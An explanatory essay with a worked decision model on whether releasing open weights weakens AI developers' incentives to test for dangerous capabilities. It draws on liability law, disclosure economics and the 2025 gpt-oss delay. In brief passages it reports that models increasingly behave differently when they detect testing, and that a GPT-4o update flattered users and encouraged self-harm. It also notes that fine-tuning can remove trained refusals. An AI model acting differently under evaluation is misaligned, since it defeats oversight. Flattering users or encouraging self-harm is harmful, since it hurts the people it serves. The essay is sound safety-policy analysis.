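# Does open-weight release weaken developers' incentives to test for dangerous capabilities?

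## What open-weight release and dangerous-capability testing involve

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and modify. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and people can use it only through a website or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). Before releasing either kind of model, some developers run dangerous-capability tests, which check whether the model could materially help cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack, a biological or chemical attack, or a loss of human control over AI.

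Dangerous-capability tests take time and money, and a bad result can delay or stop a release. A developer that plans to publish the weights might have a stronger incentive to test than one that only hosts its model, because it cannot recall the weights once they are out. Its incentive might also be weaker, because it will not see most of the misuse and may bear little of the harm.

### What a copy of the weights allows

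Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns its inputs into useful outputs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the weights gets the product of that spending and needs only the hardware to run it. That hardware is an obstacle for the largest models, though much smaller ones run on a phone. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), so at one byte per parameter the file would take up 2.8 terabytes.

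Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model offline and keep their data on their own premises. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. They can also edit the weights directly, merge them with another model's, and pass the altered version on. A host can prevent nearly all of this. It sees the requests, closes the accounts of people who misuse the model, and can repair a flaw for every user at once. Some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this can override a hosted model's guardrails too, though the host can withdraw the service.

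A safeguard is anything that limits harmful use of a model's capabilities, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans. The developer's filters and bans run on its own servers, so they don't apply when other people run copies of the weights themselves. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone with a copy can try to remove them with further training.

News coverage often calls open-weight models "open source", but most don't fit the traditional meaning of that term. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that in science and software, it traditionally implies that code, data and methods are all public. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*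 (2026), none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Fully open releases do exist, such as a Swiss public consortium's national model, which Mozilla says was released with its weights, data and training code. Some open-weight licences also forbid certain uses, but a licence is weak protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users took up Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the terms. The term "open-weight" covers all these cases because access to the weights lets users repurpose the model.

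Developers can also use a staged release, which opens access to a model in steps, for example to vetted testers, then through a hosted service, then as downloadable weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported at the time that Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 17 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot met that deadline. A developer can release a hosted model's weights at any point but cannot undo that release.

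### Why developers publish weights, and which ones do

The case for openness is strong. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, concluded in a 2024 report that open weights bring less well-funded groups into AI research, reduce a few large companies' control of the market, and let people use a model without handing their data to a third party. Amazon (2026) says it released its Ergo model openly partly because customers want that kind of control. Users can also adapt open models to languages and trades that a large company would not serve, and Bengio and colleagues add that without such access, poorer regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits. Open weights help safety work too. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, outsiders can check a developer's claims, and defenders can run a model on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities. Even the forum post *When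 is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, whose author worries most about AI takeover, acknowledges that open weights speed up safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do. For models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the added risk.

Chinese companies lead open-weight development in 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December, at a level the best public hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.AI (GLM) are the other large Chinese developers. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to figures Xinhua reported in July. The strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, and Raschka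 put it 177 days behind the best hosted models. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron are older or smaller but popular. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that adoption of one model from each family was roughly 17 to 20 times the target for its size. Meta has published its Llama models for years, and Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer. Open-weight models now trail hosted ones by months, so a capability that worries developers of hosted models today is likely to concern open-weight developers soon.

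### A dangerous-capability test from start to finish

A test begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm and how the AI model would help. The threat model should identify any step where would-be attackers usually fail. The test should then measure how much the AI model helps with that step, because general knowledge of the subject may not change whether they succeed.

Evaluators then choose tasks. Amazon's evaluation of its hosted model Nova Premier, by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), is a fairly typical example. It covered three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; and the automation of AI research. The team used automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or exercises, and expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model and adapt as they go. It also ran uplift studies, which compare how far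 people get on a task with and without the model's help. These studies measure how much the model helps people more directly than benchmarks do, but they cost far more.

The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and a model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed with better tools or more attempts. What evaluators find therefore depends largely on how hard they try. Amazon calls its versions of this step "maximal capability assessments" in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD.

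Developers compare the test result with a threshold, a level of capability that they decided in advance should trigger a response. Some set the threshold by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Developers then decide whether to release the model. Krishna and colleagues judged Amazon's Nova Premier safe to release. If it had reached a threshold, Amazon's stated policy would have required suitable safeguards before deployment.

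That last option is much more limited for an open-weight model, because most of the safeguards a host would add are lost once the weights are published. Tse and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, therefore argue that developers should respond at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They sort the outcomes into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even for versions someone has maliciously retrained, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

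Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the testers had little access or few resources. They also warn that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. A developer that would rather not know about a dangerous capability can therefore run a low-budget test that finds nothing instead of skipping testing altogether.

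### Testing, testing for open weights, publishing and acting

Saying that a developer "tests its models" can mean that it runs a test, runs one suited to open weights, publishes the result, or acts on it. A developer can run either kind of test without publishing the result or acting on it, and doing one of these things well is poor evidence that it does the others.

A developer that runs its usual tests on an open-weight model exactly as it will ship, refusals included, learns little about what a hostile user could do by modifying the weights. To account for that user, the developer has to go further, as in a worst-case fine-tuning test, where it retrains its own model as a misuser might and measures the result. OpenAI, which calls this malicious fine-tuning, did it for gpt-oss in 2025, and according to Bengio and colleagues it reported that the retrained versions stayed below its "high"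 capability thresholds. Tse and colleagues want developers to treat such tests as a necessary step before any frontier open-weight release, because ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Retraining gives a closer estimate, although a better-equipped attacker could still go further than the developer did.

A developer can test a model without publishing the results. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it gave no public assessment of the models against its own safety framework, as Özcan and colleagues observed. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta ran a thorough assessment, a thin one, or none. Any tally of public documents, including a survey of 37 model families, has the same limit because it measures only what developers disclosed. The lack of a published assessment is still some evidence that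 there was no good result to report, because a developer with a good result usually has reason to show it. But there are also ordinary reasons to withhold a report, such as the danger of publishing hazardous details.

Developers act on a test when they let its result change the release date, the form of access, the training data, or whether they release the weights at all. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is a recent case. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, so it is partly the developer's own. In this account, testing affected when the weights came out. It is harder to say whether any result would have kept them private, because Z.AI did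 release them.

### Incentive, ability and selection

If open-weight developers tested less than hosts, that alone would not show that openness had weakened their incentive to test, because there are at least two other possible explanations.

One factor is a developer's ability to test. A serious biological or cyber evaluation requires money, computing power and scarce specialists, and a worst-case fine-tuning test also requires further training of the model. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A company in that position can serve fewer paying customers when it assigns processors to testing, whether or not it releases its weights.

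The other is selection, meaning that the companies that choose openness differ from those that do not. Krywko suggests that publishing K3 made practical sense for Moonshot because other firms could then run the model on their own machines. Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, argues that Nvidia, which sells chips, supports open models to avoid depending on a few giant customers that might design their own chips. Neither motive is good evidence of the company's attitude to safety, but each goes with a particular size, budget and set of customers, any of which could affect testing. Selection also occurs among the models of a single company. A developer may keep its most capable model on its own servers and publish a weaker one, which gets lighter testing simply because it needs less.

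The effect of open-weight release on incentives is whether planning to publish a model's weights, rather than host the model, raises or lowers the developer's private return to testing. The comparison uses the same developer and model and holds ability to test fixed, so the effect doesn't include differences in ability or in which developers choose to publish. The private return is what the developer expects to gain from deciding with the test result rather than without it, minus the cost of the test.

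The question concerns developers' private incentives. A test that prevents a disaster is worth a great deal to the public, but the developer gains only in proportion to the share of the harm it would have borne itself, through liability, fines, lost business or concern for the victims. Law can raise this share. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models above a certain level of capability, and it presumes that a model qualifies once its training compute passes a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers at present bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. This is also true of developers that host their models instead of releasing the weights, so showing that open-weight developers test less than the public would want is not enough to answer the question. We also need to know whether planning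 to publish the weights makes that shortfall larger or smaller.

Nobody can observe the same model under both open-weight and closed release plans. The closest comparison is between models from a company that releases both kinds, such as OpenAI with GPT-5 and gpt-oss, or Amazon with Nova Premier and Ergo. Comparing models within one company removes most of the differences in money, staff and outlook, but the models themselves still differ, and those differences can be large enough to explain a gap in testing on their own.

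## When a test is worth its cost to the developer

A developer with a finished model can release it untested, or pay for a dangerous-capability test and then decide whether to release it. The test's value to the developer, before subtracting its cost, comes from the chance that the result will change that decision. If the developer would do the same thing whatever the result, even a perfectly accurate test is worth nothing to it.

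Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a version of this for a firm that runs an AI agent and can pay reviewers to score it and engineers to repair it. If the firm cannot make repairs, or fixed its repair schedule in advance, the scores are worthless and the firm loses what it paid for them. The scores are also worthless if repairs are free and engineers plentiful, because the firm then repairs everything anyway. Between these extremes, the firm can use the scores to choose which repairs to make. Zhang and Esposito derive these results mathematically and do not test them on their own data, which come from an agent that conducts job interviews. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) offers similar practical advice that evaluators should identify the decision before choosing the threat model and the threshold.

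For an AI developer, the "repairs" are the steps it can take to address a dangerous capability before release. A host has more of these options than an open-weight developer, and a small decision model shows how much that matters.

### Two developers, one set of numbers

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.1 chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing the model earns a profit of 100, in any unit of money. If the model is dangerous and nobody limits the damage, the release does 1,000 of harm to society. The developer bears a share *s* of the harm, so at *s* = 0.05 it would bear 50. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes a private laboratory's aims in the same form, as profit minus the share of the harm that the laboratory counts as its own.

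Without a test, the open-weight developer expects to earn 100 and to bear 0.1 × 1000*s*, or 100*s*, of harm. Since *s* is below 1, it releases the model.

Now give it a perfectly accurate test. Nine times in ten the result is good, and the developer releases the model as it would have done anyway. One time in ten the result is bad. The developer can then hold the model back and earn nothing, or release it anyway, earn 100 and bear 1000*s*. It holds back only if 1000*s* is more than 100, and doing so saves it the difference. The test is therefore worth

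0.1 × max(0, 1000*s* − 100),

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets.

The host faces the same chance of danger and the same profit. If it releases a dangerous model untested, it notices the misuse and corrects 80% of the harm, which leaves 200, and it bears 200*s*. If it tests first and gets a bad result, it can add safeguards that cost 1 and remove 90% of the harm. That leaves 100, of which it bears 100*s*. When the model is dangerous, the test therefore saves the host 100*s* and leads it to spend 1. The test is worth

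0.1 × (100*s* − 1),

or nothing if *s* is below 0.01, because the safeguards would then cost the host more than they save it.

| Share of harm borne (*s*) | Value of the test to the open-weight developer | Value of the test to the host |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 4.9 |

At *s* = 0.05, an open-weight developer that knew its model was dangerous would still release it, because it would earn 100 and bear only 50 of the harm. The test result cannot change its decision, so the test is worth nothing. After a bad result, the host would spend 1 on safeguards and save 5, a gain of 4. The chance of a bad result is 0.1, so the host's test is worth 0.4. At *s* = 0.5, the open-weight developer would bear 500 if it released a dangerous model. Holding the model back would leave it 400 better off, so its test is worth 40. The host would gain only 49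 from a bad result, because it would have corrected most of the harm later, so its test is worth 4.9. The two tests are worth the same at *s* = 0.11.

Whether either developer tests also depends on what the test costs. If it costs 0.3, the host tests once the share *s* passes 0.04, and the open-weight developer only once *s* passes 0.103. Between those values, openness weakens the incentive enough that the open-weight developer doesn't test. If the test costs 2, the open-weight developer tests above *s* = 0.12 and the host only above 0.21, so the host skips the test for shares in between. Open-weight testing may well be more expensive because it also requires worst-case fine-tuning. At a cost of 10, the open-weight developer tests only above *s* = 0.2.

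A developer that bore all the harm would value the test at 90 if it planned to publish the weights and at about 10 if it planned to host. If profit is a fair measure of what society gains from the release, the test is worth the same amounts to society, provided the developer acts on the result as society would want. When the developer bears only 5% of the harm (*s* = 0.05), the test's value to the developer falls short of its value to society by 90 if it plans to publish the weights and by less than 10 if it plans to host. Bearing a low share of the harm is therefore a much bigger problem when the developer plans to publish the weights.

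### Which assumptions drive the result

The open-weight developer's threshold, *s* = 0.1, is the profit from release divided by the harm. If the profit were 300, the threshold would be 0.3. The chance that the model is dangerous does not affect the threshold. At *s* = 0.05, the developer would release even a model it knew was dangerous.

Above the threshold, the test's value does depend on that chance. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and the developer thinks there is a 0.3 chance of danger. Releasing the model untested would earn the developer 100 and cost it an expected 150, so it would hold the model back. A test would have a 0.7 chance of clearing the model and letting the developer earn the 100, which makes the test worth 70. A developer that is too worried to release a model untested therefore has a commercial reason to test it.

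At low *s*, the test is worth nothing to the open-weight developer because the developer's only alternative to releasing the model is to give up the whole profit. Any cheaper alternative, such as retraining the model on data with the dangerous material filtered out, could make the test worth something even to a developer that would never withhold a model.

The host's ability to correct harm after release matters just as much. If it could correct none of that harm, perhaps because a single attack does all the damage before anyone notices, its test would be worth 0.1 × (900*s* − 1), which is 4.4 at *s* = 0.05 and 44.9 at *s* = 0.5. The test would then be worth more to the host than to the open-weight developer at any share below 0.99, so the order would hardly ever reverse. Testing becomes more valuable to the host as its options before release increase, and less valuable as its options afterwards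 increase. Which effect is larger depends on the type of harm, because a host can interrupt a slow fraud campaign but cannot undo the release of a pathogen.

The decision model also assumes that the host needs the test result to build the right safeguards. If the host could add the same safeguards without testing, it would do so whenever *s* was above 0.1, since they cost only 1. A test would then save the host only the cost of unneeded safeguards, worth at most 0.9. This is Zhang and Esposito's case of the firm that repairs everything. The order would still reverse at almost the same point, *s* = 0.109, but at *s* = 0.5 the host's test would be worth 0.9 instead of 4.9.

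Both developers bear the same share of the harm in each row of the table. In practice, the share may depend on whether the developer publishes the weights. If a host bore 0.2 of the harm and an open-weight developer 0.05, the relevant comparison would be between 1.9 and 0.

### The cost of knowing

Even a free test can leave a developer worse off, because other people can react to the result. Customers may leave, regulators may ask questions, and a victim's lawyers may obtain the report and show that the developer knew about the danger. If nobody else could react, free information could not leave the developer worse off, because the developer could ignore it.

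Suppose a developer that releases a model after a bad test result expects to lose an extra 20 because it knew about the result. At *s* = 0.05, the open-weight developer still releases the model, so the test's only effect is a one-in-ten chance of losing the 20. The test is now worth −2, and the developer would refuse it even if it were free. At *s* = 0.5, the same developer would hold back a dangerous model and avoid the extra loss, so its test is still worth 40. The host deploys the model with safeguards at both values of *s*. If it also loses the extra 20 after a bad result, its test is worth −1.6 at *s* = 0.05 and 2.9 at *s* = 0.5.

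A harsher penalty doesn't necessarily encourage testing. If releasing a model known to be dangerous cost the developer an extra 60, the open-weight developer at *s* = 0.05 would hold it back, as the public wants. But it would lose the 50 it would have made by releasing the model without testing. The test would be worth −5, so the developer would have even more reason to avoid it.

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, finds a similar incentive in American law on toxic products. A person who sues over a disease that appears decades after exposure must produce scientific research showing that the product can cause it, and usually only the manufacturer can do that research. Wagner argues that a manufacturer that does no research is therefore practically immune from liability, while one that does may give evidence to the people who will sue it. Some courts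 accept a defence that the manufacturer's testing was state of the art, but others do not, and the plaintiff usually chooses where to sue. If a court decides that the testing fell slightly short, the manufacturer loses the defence and its own findings can count against it. Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and holds the liability rules partly responsible. The figure doesn't show how much of the missing research is due to those rules, since testing also costs money and regulators seldom insisted on it.

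Wagner's argument applies to harms that are slow and hard to trace, and Wagner says it may not hold for injuries that appear immediately. AI misuse falls between the two. A cyberattack is easy to see, but a victim would struggle to prove that a particular model made the difference. A pre-release test showing that the model greatly helps novices attack networks would supply some of that proof.

A developer that does not test still runs some legal risk. American courts have refused to treat a failure to test as a separate ground for suing. Bexis (2010), on the *Drug and Device Law* blog, quotes a Pennsylvania ruling to that effect and cites a similar one from South Carolina. But a plaintiff can still claim that the product's design was defective, or that the maker should have known enough to warn people. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when leading AI companies publicly acknowledge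 catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the argument that reasonable care requires those standards. A developer in such an industry would find it harder to claim that it didn't know about the risks.

Testing can also help a developer defend itself. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer that can document comprehensive red-teaming and sound safety constraints has a concrete legal defence, with lower litigation costs and insurance premiums. *Catastrophic Liability* similarly finds that transparency lowers the exposure of responsible companies in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury investigators' findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. These claims are compatible, because records protect a developer that got a good result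 or responded to a bad one, but incriminate a developer that got a bad result and released the model unchanged, as the open-weight developer at *s* = 0.05 would.

Lawmakers could instead raise *s* itself by making developers liable whether or not they knew of the danger. In the decision model, this works well once *s* passes 0.1, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. If its assets are worth 80, damages can make it bear at most 0.08 of a harm of 1,000, and it would still release. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to firms that build on its AI, and shows that liability for the provider has two opposing effects. It raises investment in safety directly, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less to invest. Either effect can be larger. In one case, the provider passes the liability on through higher access fees and nobody's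 investment changes. A developer that gives its weights away cannot shift the cost this way because it charges no access fee. Liability might therefore affect it more than a host, provided that someone could trace the harm to its model and the company could pay.

People also avoid knowledge for reasons unrelated to courts. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reviews experiments based on the dictator game, in which one participant decides how to divide money with another who has no say. When participants can avoid finding out how their choice affects the other person, some use the uncertainty as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair. Psychologists call this "moral wiggle room", and other research suggests that ignorance also protects people's self-image. Such games can't reliably predict a company's testing budget, but they suggest that a manager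 who would feel bound to stop a release after a bad result might prefer not to order the test. In the decision model, that manager's conscience raises *s* only after the result arrives.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Making developers publish their test results is one possible remedy for hidden dangers, but it can backfire, according to economic research that dates back to the 1980s and mostly concerns ordinary products.

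A duty to disclose is unnecessary when every seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it for free. The seller with the best product discloses to stand out. Buyers then assume that any silent seller is below the best, so the second-best discloses too, and so on until only the worst is silent. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, call this the "unraveling result" and list the strong assumptions behind it, including that sellers know their own quality.

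Sellers can hide bad test results if some other sellers don't know the quality of their own products. In *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Golding (1982) supposes that some tests are inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can then claim that it doesn't know the quality, or that it never ran the test, and outsiders will rarely catch the lie. Golding's equations imply that if quality is spread evenly and a quarter of tests are inconclusive, sellers who do get a result conceal the worst third of results. They conceal more when tests are less reliable. Dangerous-capability tests are often inconclusive, so outsiders can infer less from an AI developer's silence than from a car dealer's.

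A duty to disclose stops sellers from hiding a bad result, but it also gives them a reason not to test. Matthews and Postlewaite published an early version of this argument in 1985. Dranove and Jin illustrate it with a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to publish everything it found. Testing is free in Matthews and Postlewaite's analysis, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, so cost cannot explain why sellers in that analysis avoid it.

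In Polinsky and Shavell's model (*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, 2010), firms can pay to learn how much harm their product will do, and buyers pay less for a product they think is risky. The information is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary, for two reasons. A firm that learns bad news can keep quiet and charge more than it could if buyers knew. And a firm that learns nothing does worse under voluntary disclosure, because buyers suspect it of hiding bad news. If disclosure is mandatory and the state can enforce it, buyers take silence to mean only that the firm hasn't tested, so they assume an average risk.

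The same thing can happen to the open-weight developer at *s* = 0.05, for which the test was worth nothing. Suppose publishing a good result brings it 2 in extra business, publishing a bad one costs it 30, and nobody can tell whether a silent developer has tested. If disclosure is voluntary, the developer publishes good results and hides bad ones, so the test is worth 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. If it must publish whatever it finds, the test is worth 1.8 − 0.1 × 30, or −1.2. The duty to publish therefore stops the developer from running a test that costs less than 1.8, which it would otherwise have run.

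Requiring the test itself removes this way out. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, a duty to disclose would not discourage testing. The EU's AI Act requires both evaluation and reporting for systemic-risk models. But the test is hard to specify. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who had to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not have to test how long the cables lasted. Mattress makers had to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. An AI developer that must test, but would rather not know the result, has every reason to do only what the rule specifies. If it can also design the test, it may choose an easy one. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail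 tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a public authority could do better by raising the standard for a pass.

Economists disagree about whether less testing is bad. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that sellers should have to disclose. Golding also found that firms test too much, but warned that such results depend heavily on the assumptions. Polinsky and Shavell found that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better. They expected firms to test too little when disclosure is mandatory, because firms capture only part of what the information is worth to buyers.

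Too little testing for dangerous AI capabilities is a more likely problem than too much, partly because of who gets hurt. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the victims are the buyers, who pay less for a riskier product, so the firm bears some of the harm through a lower price. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease mostly never chose the AI model involved. Some of its users may even want the dangerous capability, and they would learn where to find it from a published bad result. Polinsky and Shavell also show that the disclosure rule stops mattering to buyers when a firm must compensate them for all harm regardless of fault, but strangers harmed by an open-weight model cannot count on such compensation.

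The other feature is that developers often suspect the answer before they test. Bar-Gill and Porat analyse a homeowner who has reason to think there is water under the house and could hire a surveyor before selling. They show that Shavell's case for mandatory disclosure depends on the seller knowing no more than the buyer at the start. When bad news is useful because someone can then fix the problem, a duty to disclose encourages the wrong owners to investigate. Owners of good houses commission surveys to set themselves apart, while owners who suspect trouble skip the survey and pass for average. An AI developer is in much the same position as the homeowner, because it has watched its model through months of training. Bar-Gill and Porat propose a compromise that requires disclosure only after the sale, which discourages investigation less. For open weights, this would give up most of the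 benefit because nobody could withdraw the model by then, although defenders could still prepare.

Disclosure can also help competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a laboratory whose verified warning about a dangerous capability also reveals how far its research has got, so a rival may speed up. In the model, more advanced laboratories lose more from this and withhold their reports more often. This matters less to a developer that is about to publish the weights, which will reveal its progress anyway, unless a bad result leads it to hold the model back. Rivals might then first learn of its progress from the warning.

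Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested a safe harbour, which would legally protect developers that report what they find. In the decision model, this would remove the extra 20 that a developer pays for having known about the danger. The open-weight developer at *s* = 0.05 would then have no reason either to avoid the test or to run it. A broader immunity, covering the harm as well as the report, would lower *s* and make testing less valuable to every developer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against one version of this, blanket immunity in exchange for certification.

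### Imperfect tests and developers who do not calculate

The figures so far assume a perfectly accurate test. Real tests can miss a danger, so *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats a test as an estimate of the least that a model can do. If a test catches six dangerous models in ten and never raises a false alarm, its value to either developer falls to six-tenths of what it was, from 40 to 24 for the open-weight developer at *s* = 0.5 and from 4.9 to 2.9 for the host.

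False alarms cost the open-weight developer far more than the host. Suppose the test catches every dangerous model but also flags one safe model in ten. The host then sometimes spends 1 on safeguards it didn't need, at an expected cost of 0.09. The open-weight developer sometimes gives up a profit of 100 unnecessarily, at an expected cost of 9. It will now act on a bad result only if *s* is above 0.19, up from 0.1 before. An open-weight developer therefore has good reason to want a second, more precise test before it holds a model back, but it also has a ready excuse for dismissing a bad result.

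*Expert Survey* (2025) notes that regulatory standards can tempt developers to make a model look less capable than it is. In the decision model, a developer that wants a good result to publish but would release the model regardless gains nothing from a test that is likely to find danger, so it prefers a weak test.

The model also treats a developer as one person with one value of *s*, but people within a company disagree. A researcher who would feel responsible for a thousand deaths has a much higher *s* than the shareholders do, and may run the test without asking what it is worth to the company. Staff who learn of a bad result can argue for delay, resign or tell the press, any of which makes releasing the AI model anyway more damaging to the company. This could lead managers to act on the result, or to stop staff from running such tests.

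Most companies don't do calculations like these. Any estimate of the chance that a new model is dangerous could be off by a factor of several, and the possible harm is even harder to estimate. A company may test because its competitors do, because a large customer asked, or because the tests also show how good the product is. Such habits can keep a testing programme going even when its value in the decision model is zero. They are easy to keep while the results are good, and an open-weight developer finds out how strong its habit is only when a result is bad and acting on it means giving up the release.

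## No recall and no monitoring after release

In the decision model, an open-weight developer cannot correct any of the harm that follows a release because, unlike a developer that hosts its model, it can neither take the model back nor see what people do with it.

Recalling a model is useful even for ordinary flaws. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as open weights in August 2025. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to withdraw those copies.

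Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it or upload it elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version of a flawed model, but people running the old version choose whether to switch, and anyone exploiting the flaw has good reason not to.

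### One chance to decide

A host can treat the first weeks after launch as a continuation of its tests. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the host can tighten the filters or shut the model down. An open-weight developer might learn just as much in those weeks but could do little about it, so it needs to know about any danger before release. On this argument, irreversibility makes testing more valuable. Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that it makes "every pre-release action all the more important".

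A published model can also become more dangerous after release. Casper and colleagues point out that a little further training, or more reasoning steps, can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. If someone discovers a new way to do this a year after launch, a developer that hosts its model can retest it and respond, but an open-weight developer has to allow for such methods in its tests before release. That calls for harder tests and a wider safety margin.

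The opposing argument is that open-weight developers have less use for test results. A company that hosts its model can use a result for as long as it offers the model, for instance to decide how strict its filters should be. An open-weight developer mainly uses it once, when deciding whether to publish the weights. If the developer has already promised the weights, or built its business on releasing them, a test can only get in the way of the release, which gives managers a reason not to order one.

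As in the decision model, which argument applies depends on the share of the harm the developer bears. If that share is low, the higher stakes give the developer very little extra reason to risk losing the release by testing.

The opposing argument does overstate how much a developer loses from a bad test result, because the developer can postpone a release instead of cancelling it. Özcan and colleagues recommend deferring release wherever it isn't yet safe. A delay gives the developer time to retrain the model and gives defenders time to patch the systems it could attack. The developer loses only some weeks or months of benefit from the release, so delay is one of the milder alternatives to cancelling that can make a test worthwhile even when the developer bears only a small share of the harm.

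Because release is irreversible, it also requires more assurance than current tests can provide. In a passage that Zhang quotes, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. That same month, according to Zhang, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model, so it can respond if the model turns out to provide such help. A developer that published weights despite the same doubt could not withdraw them. A careful developer might respond by testing more, but a careless one could argue that testing is pointless if no result can show that the model is safe.

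### OpenAI's postponement in 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI gave irreversibility as a reason for more testing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the release of gpt-oss, planned for the following week, to allow additional safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led research at OpenAI, as saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning retired from service.

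OpenAI released the model on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*), less than four weeks after announcing the delay and about three weeks after the planned launch.

The episode is good evidence that irreversibility can lead a developer to test more. OpenAI accepted a public delay at an awkward time, and Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, presented the delay as a sign that the company was struggling to keep pace with Chinese open-weight developers. OpenAI also did the extra testing, as shown by a study it published in which it retrained the model for malicious tasks.

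The episode is weaker evidence on whether OpenAI would have acted on a bad result. OpenAI concluded that the model was safe enough and published the weights, so nobody outside the company knows what finding would have stopped the release. Safety tests also may not have taken up the whole three weeks. OpenAI had already postponed the model in June for a different reason, and a company that needs more time for any purpose would rather say it is being careful. Altman said this kind of release was new for OpenAI, which had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2. OpenAI may have done some of the additional testing because it was inexperienced, in which case it would do less for a second release.

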